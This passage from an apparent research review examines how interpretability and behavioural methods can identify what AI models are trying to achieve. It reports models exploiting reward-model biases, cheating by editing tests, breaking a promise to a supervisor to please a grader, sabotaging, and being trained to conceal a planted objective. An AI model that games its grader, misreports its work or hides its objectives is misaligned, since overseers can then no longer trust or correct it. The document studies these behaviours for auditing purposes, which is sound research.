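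A separate model read each conversation and predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly included the cause only 0.6% of the time.

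This matters for objectives because a claim about what a model is trying to achieve implies that it would act differently if circumstances changed. However, many of these behaviours were simple mistakes with no particular objective behind them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that these tools may be better suited to more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

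Højmark and colleagues studied the same ambiguity using only behaviour. A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to please its grader act the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the models believed the developers and the grader each wanted.

They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader G prefers some feature f of an answer and another party D prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If R is how often a copy's answers have the feature, the difference between the copies is

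Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D doesn't) − logit R(D prefers f, G doesn't),

where logit R is the log-odds of R. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe both parties. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues described only one, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style that it had learned EU law required, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply. Similarly, a model that learned only what graders like might assume that users like it too.

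They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then either keep its promise or break it to complete the task. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task completed, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Δ |
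|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Whether the late version kept its word depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. In 14 coding evaluations, the models' preference for the grader's coding style over those of users, leadership and EU law also tended to grow during training. Preferences among the other parties changed much less, so o3 was not just becoming more responsive to whatever the documents described.

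To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its new preference least well.

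They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by rewarding code that passed tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The grader's average advantage in one coding style rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The method can miss a preference for the grader if the model doesn't recall the documents during the task. It doesn't show why a model favors the grader, because a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being modified would both produce a positive Δ. It also compares only the parties that the researchers chose to describe.

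### Planted objectives and unplanned ones

The o3 results concern a tendency that nobody set out to create, but there is no known correct answer to check them against. Marks and colleagues had something closer to one because they deliberately trained the model to have the objective, but this may have made it unlike an objective that arises by itself.

One difference is that planted behaviours may be easier to isolate. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts a model's original weights from its weights after further training, then keeps only the largest component of the difference:

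ΔW ≈ σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ,

where u₁ and v₁ are directions and σ₁ is the size of the change along them. This isolated the planted behaviours in AuditBench's models, which suggests that training had concentrated them in a small part of the weights. An objective that develops over a long period of reinforcement learning would form alongside many other abilities, and there may be no version of the model that has all the abilities but lacks the objective.

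Training a model to conceal a planted objective could make that objective harder to find than an unplanned one. Marks and colleagues trained their model specifically to withstand questioning, whereas the o3 versions often gave themselves away, openly reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of cases in Højmark and colleagues' evaluations for this behaviour. Behavioural audits can work well when a model has not been trained in concealment. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not wrongly accuse either of two harmless ones.

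The details of the training also affect how well the tools work, a point that *The Model Organism Lottery (2026)* makes about interpretability in general in its subtitle. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, though both types had the same 14 behaviours. Because the difference is so large, a tool's success rate on planted behaviours is a poor guide to how well it would do on an unplanned one.

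*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recommends creating test models by a process that could plausibly produce the real problem, since similar training should lead to roughly similar representations. Redwood's cheating models fit this better than Marks and colleagues' model does, because they learned to cheat by being rewarded for it, without needing training documents about what graders like.

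### An objective or knowledge of reward models?

The feature in Llama responds both when the model reads about the biases and when it exploits them. It might help make the model pursue high scores. But it might instead represent the topic of reward models, and could become active whenever Llama does something the documents describe. Or it could respond to film recommendations and needless decimals simply because the documents mention them often. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues observed when the feature was active but did not report changing it, so their evidence can't show which explanation is right.

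Some causal evidence comes from a model that nobody deliberately trained to be interested in graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in. Both this difference and the model's unverbalised reasoning about graders grew during training. Steering against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model therefore seems to use what it knows about graders, but this doesn't show whether it values approval itself or something else that approval brings, because it would need that knowledge either way.

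The o3 experiment also separates what a model knows from how it uses that knowledge. The early and late versions read the same documents, but their beliefs about the grader had very different effects on whether they kept a promise. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the late version had absorbed the documents better, but found that this didn't adequately explain the change. Training probably increased the influence of those beliefs on the model's choices.

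Researchers could combine this method with the feature in Llama. They could first train Llama on new documents stating that reward models now give lower scores to recipes with chocolate. If Llama's objective is to get high scores from reward models, it should leave chocolate out of its recipes, but if it has only learned a habit, it should keep adding chocolate.

Researchers could then suppress the feature in the version of Llama that had not yet learned to conceal anything, and ask it what reward models rate highly. If it stopped exploiting the biases and could no longer describe them, the edit might only have removed its knowledge of them, just as an edit to the maze mouse may only have hidden the cheese from it. If it could still list the biases but no longer exploited them, the feature would represent more than knowledge of the biases.

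## How far each case identifies an objective

The feature in Llama may represent an objective, or only knowledge of what reward models score highly. Each of the other cases is also consistent with at least two explanations.

| Case | What researchers read | Where the candidate objective came from | Strongest causal test | Rivals separated | Rivals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agent | The cheese's location | The training reward and the mouse's trips to the corner | Changing one activation often sent the mouse to another square | "Reach the corner" alone fails | Several goals, or one that combines cheese and corner |
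| Sokoban agent | Planned routes | The training reward | Adding a missing step to the plan often made the agent solve the level | "Fill a target as soon as possible" from "solve the level" | A preference for short routes, or a search that finds them first |
| Chess network | Future moves and the expected result | The rules of chess, and a suspicion about safe play | Steering against safe play recovered most forgotten puzzles | "Stay safe" alone fails | Winning with some misjudged sacrifices, or winning and staying safe |
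| Language model on a grid | A rough map and the next moves | The prompt | Swapping the written reasoning usually changed the move | A strong desire for keys is unlikely | A weak desire for keys, a false belief about needing them, or distraction |
| Language model writing rhymes | The planned last word | The prompt | Injecting a word at the line break often made Claude end its line with it | None | Following the request, pleasing the user, or writing likely text |
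| Language model forecasting success | The chance of a correct answer | The researchers' labels | Adding a value vector made the model backtrack less | None | Being correct, winning approval, or finishing quickly |
| Language model with a hidden objective | A feature active where the model exploits a bias | The researchers who planted it | None on the feature itself | A separate habit for each bias is unlikely | Pleasing reward models, or doing what the documents describe |

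Much of the fifth column rests on behavioural evidence. The mouse's choices had already shown that reaching the corner was not its only objective, and the chess network made too many sacrifices for safety to be its only one. Llama also exploited biases it had never practised exploiting, which counted against the idea that it had learned a separate habit for each. Internal evidence contributed most in Sokoban, where the agent's plans showed why it was failing and an edit confirmed the explanation. Even there, giving the agent more time to think had pointed to the same explanation.

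### Why the rivals remain

Belief and desire are hard to tell apart because they produce actions jointly, so an edit that changes the action may have changed either one. If an agent always walks to the square its network marks, the mark could mean "the cheese is here" or "go here", and no experiment on the agent's choices could distinguish them. The maze mouse sometimes passes up cheese that its network has marked, so the mark can't be its whole desire.

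The possibility of error may help distinguish a belief from a goal. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt three criteria for calling an internal state a representation: it carries information about something, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. An agent that believes the cheese is on an empty square is wrong about the cheese, but an agent that wants to reach an empty square isn't mistaken about anything. Researchers could therefore edit the internal state once and then let the agent observe the true situation. If the edit changed a belief, the state should return to normal, but if it changed a goal, the change should persist.

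This test needs an agent with memory, so it can't be run on the maze network, which recomputes everything at each step. The Sokoban agent does have memory, and it usually returned to a better plan when researchers stopped forcing a worse one on it. The edits apparently changed the plan but not whatever goal the plan served.

A probe is limited by its labels. The map probe, for example, had no category for keys. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but someone still has to name the features, and several names can fit the same feature.

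Methods of both kinds can also produce spurious findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Running the same method on a random network is therefore a necessary control, though it won't detect that a probe has the wrong label.

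Even a correct reading may not predict the choice. The information may be present but have no effect, or it may affect the choice but be outweighed by something else. These two cases look the same if researchers record only the chosen action, so they should also record the probabilities of the alternatives. Removing an unused signal leaves those probabilities unchanged, whereas removing an overridden one makes the action it favors even less likely, as happened with the chess network's queen sacrifice. Overriding also occurs in positions that aren't subtle. Sandmann and colleagues report that the winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles.

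Redundancy makes a failed edit hard to interpret. If an agent stores several copies of a goal's location, removing each copy separately may have no effect, even though the agent needs that information. Researchers can look for more copies by training a new probe after each removal, but by the time every probe fails, they may have damaged much else in the agent's representations.

Steering can overstate a variable's role, because it shows that the variable can drive a choice even if it normally doesn't. Stronger evidence would come from inserting values that the network produces in ordinary situations and showing that the behaviour stops without the variable.

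The last limit is that most of the studies examined one goal that researchers already knew. Choosing between two listed candidates is much easier than finding one that nobody has listed. Researchers also learn little about false alarms by studying known goals. Suppose a tool detects 90% of hidden objectives but raises an alarm for 10% of models that have none. If one model in 100 has a hidden objective, only about 8% of alarms will be correct.

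### Mazes, games and language

With maze agents, the main difficulty is separating the agent's beliefs from its desires. The task requires little skill, so it is usually easy to tell whether a wrong turn comes from an inability to navigate.

Games demand more skill, so mistakes become a serious rival to preferences. Overriding also matters more, because several processes may recommend different moves.

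Nearly all of these limits apply to language models. They can reread a goal in the prompt, so editing one internal copy of it may have little effect. They switch tasks whenever a user asks, and there are far more candidate objectives than anyone could label. Most of the goals researchers have decoded from their internal representations came from the prompt.

Networks for spatial tasks are easier to interpret partly because their activations have the same layout as the environment. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so a channel's meaning at one square is probably similar at the others. Sandmann and colleagues could convert all of a layer's activations into move preferences because the chess network's policy head takes input from all 64 squares. In a language model, the same technique usually uses the activations at only one position in the text.

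Giving a language model a spatial task doesn't remove this difference. Arghal and colleagues represented each grid square as exactly one token, but they could still recover only a blurred map at the end of the prompt.

The goals in mazes and Sokoban are also places, so researchers can mark a different square and see whether the agent goes there. They couldn't do this with a goal like "please the user", which has no location. They can also compute the best route and generate thousands of new layouts. These advantages make locations and routes easier to read, but they have helped less with preferences, and researchers still don't know what rule the mouse uses to choose between the cheese and the corner.

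### Several explanations of one network

Behaviour can leave many reward functions equally plausible. Internal evidence has a similar problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies it in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

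There are several ways to compute XOR. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and then exclude the case where both are. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either holds. Méloux and colleagues looked for such algorithms in two ways:

- They searched for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR after everything else has gone, and listed the logic gates that each neuron in them could stand for. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each.
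- They started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. To pass, swapping those neurons' values between inputs had to change the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. There were 159 successful matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks were more ambiguous. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off at around four gates. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would resolve the ambiguity, much as Armstrong and Mindermann found that simplicity isn't enough to determine what an agent wants.

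Researchers' choices of method add to the ambiguity. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven aspects of how an analysis finds and tests circuits, and argues that circuit-level evidence isn't robust to reasonable changes in them.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for objectives. In all of the explanations the network computes XOR, and they differ only in how it does so. Likewise, two accounts of how the mouse compares cheese with the corner could attribute the same objective to it. The ambiguity matters when the accounts predict different choices in a new maze or after an edit. XOR left little room to look for such differences because it has only four input combinations, but an agent's environment offers many more.

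But more varied inputs may not be enough. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

### When the mapping does the work

Swapping individual neurons can miss information that a network spreads over many of them. Researchers therefore often learn a reversible map φ that re-expresses the activations h in new coordinates. They replace one part z of φ(h) with the corresponding part from another input, giving φ(h) with z replaced, and convert the result back:

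h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with z replaced).

If intervening on a network changes its output as a proposed algorithm predicts, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes trivial if φ can be any reversible function. Under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task then passes for any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations preserve all the information about the input, and that some setting of those activations can produce each possible output. In effect, φ can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's output, and return activations that produce that output.

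The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a sentence mentions two people, one gives something to the other, and a language model has to name the recipient. With a sufficiently complex map, even models with random weights seemed to implement the proposed algorithm almost perfectly. A researcher allowed equally complex maps could presumably read a cheese-seeking objective into an untrained maze network.

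The maze, Sokoban and chess experiments are far from this extreme because the researchers edited single activations, whole channels or fixed directions. A natural response to the theorem is to require similar simplicity, for example by allowing only linear maps. In the naming task, linear maps approached a perfect score only as the model learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues could offer no principled reason to assume that networks store everything linearly.

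Linear maps can fail too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features*. They imagine adding one neuron to a language model that correctly matches verbs to their subjects. The neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but nothing reads it. Suppose its value is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and that a separate direction makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. As pairs of numbers, the activations are

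"The man next to the counter": (−2, −1)

"The woman next to the counter": (2, −1).

Both sentences lead the model to write "is". Suppose we replace only the part of the first sentence's activations that lies along the diagonal (1, 1) with the corresponding part from the second. This adds 2 to each number, giving (0, 1), and the model writes "are". The subject's gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses it for that purpose. This happens because the swap turns a difference in an unused neuron into a change along a direction that affects the verb.

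The same thing happened in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers had taken seriously the hypothesis that it stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. A variable found with a linear map seemed to control this, but removing the two dimensions that the map used for it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal. However, in the 2026 paper, the direction that distinguished the inputs was also at right angles to the one that changed the answer, which is a second sign that the variable was spurious, since the two could line up for a variable that the model really used.

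A similar mistake could make a model appear to have an objective that it lacks. One direction might encode which answer a grader would approve, while another pushes the model towards a particular answer. A swap along a mixture of the two would make it seem that approval guides the model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in a network a variable is represented.

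Geiger and colleagues accept that a network may implement countless algorithms in a minimal sense, but reply that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If she has learned a general rule, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. This requirement excludes some spurious maps. For example, Sutter and colleagues' complex map failed on sentences with names it hadn't been trained on.

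Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used a model's internal variables to predict when it would answer correctly. In one task, the model had to decide whether an item's price fell between two amounts. They identified the variables it used when prices were in dollars, then changed the currency to lira and tried to predict which answers would be correct. Their best method took a variable's value from the model's run on a lira question and inserted it into runs on dollar questions that the model had answered correctly. The model's answer to the lira question was more likely to be correct if those runs then produced the same answer.

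Across five tasks, this method raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier approaches, and variables with a causal role were especially useful when the inputs changed. But Huang and colleagues knew the correct answers and had a good account of the algorithm. Researchers inferring an objective would have to predict choices that may have no correct answer.

### Does the goal depend on the observer?

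Rajcic and Søgaard would object that such predictions still don't measure a property of the agent. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well an observer's model fits the system. One existing measure, for example, is how well an agent's choices fit the hypothesis that it maximises a given utility function. If a black hole replaced the cheese, the mouse would end up in it whichever way it went. Aimless wandering and perfect pursuit would then be identical, so whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole would depend on how someone chose to model it.

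Adding a second mouse makes the observer's modeling choices matter more. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. The second mouse has to guess which, and the observer has to decide how much of this guessing to include in the model.

Their argument draws on the view that we may attribute intentions to a system whenever doing so helps us predict it, so several attributions can be equally valid. A well-known problem with this view is that some versions of it would attribute beliefs and desires to thermometers, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes. But an agent can have an objective without having desires in the full sense. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows that even thermostats have goals of some kind, whether or not they have minds.

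The best answer to Rajcic and Søgaard is that observers decide which candidate objectives to compare, how finely to divide them and which environments to use, but what the agent then chooses doesn't depend on who is watching. Langosco and colleagues' agent usually chose the yellow gem over the red line, whether an observer cared about "yellow" or "line". If someone moves the black hole to one side of the maze, wandering and pursuit no longer look the same. The effects of an edit don't depend on the observer either.

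Part of the objection still holds, because if two descriptions of a goal lead to the same choices in every situation and after every edit, there may be no further fact about which is right.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on real mice, which seem to track their progress through a task without needing to represent its goal explicitly. If artificial agents work the same way, a search for a stored goal will find nothing. Researchers could still test rival objectives by comparing the choices each one predicts with the agent's actual choices, because this doesn't assume the goal is stored anywhere.

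Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying agents in realistic simulations instead of looking for goals inside them. Simulations would produce more varied behaviour, but they could not distinguish two objectives that lead to the same behaviour in every simulation. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers make their assumptions explicit, so their position allows for a carefully designed test.

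### A test of rival objectives

Mazes are a good place to start because researchers can train many agents and generate as many forks as they need. The test would have six steps.

1. One team trains about 20 agents with different rewards, such as for finding cheese anywhere, finding it only near the corner, or reaching a yellow object. It doesn't tell the analysts which agent is which. The rewards can't serve as the answer key, since agents may misgeneralise, but they make it likely that the agents differ. Some should have rewards that no analyst is expecting.

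2. Before looking inside the agents, the analysts write down rival objectives, including "none of these". Each listed objective has to give a probability for every choice at a fork. "The mouse likes cheese" is too vague, because it doesn't say how long a detour the mouse will take.

3. They choose forks where the rivals diverge. Suppose one objective gives a left turn a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. If the first is right, each fork multiplies the odds in its favour by a typical factor of

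(0.9/0.3)^0.9 × (0.1/0.7)^0.1 ≈ 2.2.

Ten such forks would favour it by nearly 3,000 to 1. Forks where both objectives predict 0.9 would provide no evidence, however many the analysts used.

4. They fit their readouts on one set of mazes, freeze them, and predict the mouse's choices in another set from activations at its starting square. The second set should differ in kind, with larger mazes, new colours and cheese in unfamiliar places. Random networks and shuffled labels would show how well the readouts do by chance.

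5. They predict the effects of edits before making them. If they think they have found how much the mouse values cheese relative to the corner, changing it should alter the mouse's choices where the two compete. It should not change the mouse's route when only one of them is available, or the cheese's location as read by a separate probe. The new values should come from ordinary runs. The analysts should also edit random directions by the same amount, and remove the variable to see whether the mouse normally relies on it.

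6. A second group of analysts predicts the same choices from behaviour alone. It sees as many choices as the first group, and for every edited run that the first group uses, it may observe the agent in one extra maze of its own design. It can use any method, from a regression on distances to a network trained to imitate the agent. Both groups earn more points the higher the probability they gave to what the mouse actually did.

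The last step matters because a readout fitted to an agent's choices is partly a behavioural model. If it does no better than the second group, internal access has not improved the predictions, however clearly the network appears to represent cheese. The first group might still need fewer observations, so the comparison should cover several amounts of data, perhaps 50, 200 and 1,000 choices. Internal evidence would be most valuable if it worked well with the least data, or in mazes unlike any the second group had seen.

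For language models, researchers could use versions trained to please users or graders, as Højmark and colleagues did, along with a few trained for something else. They would test these models with questions on which the user's opinion, the grader's answer key and the truth all differ. The analysts would make their predictions before the model generates its first token and test them on unfamiliar subjects. They would also need to edit several layers and positions together, because a model that can attend to the question again may recover what a single edit removed.
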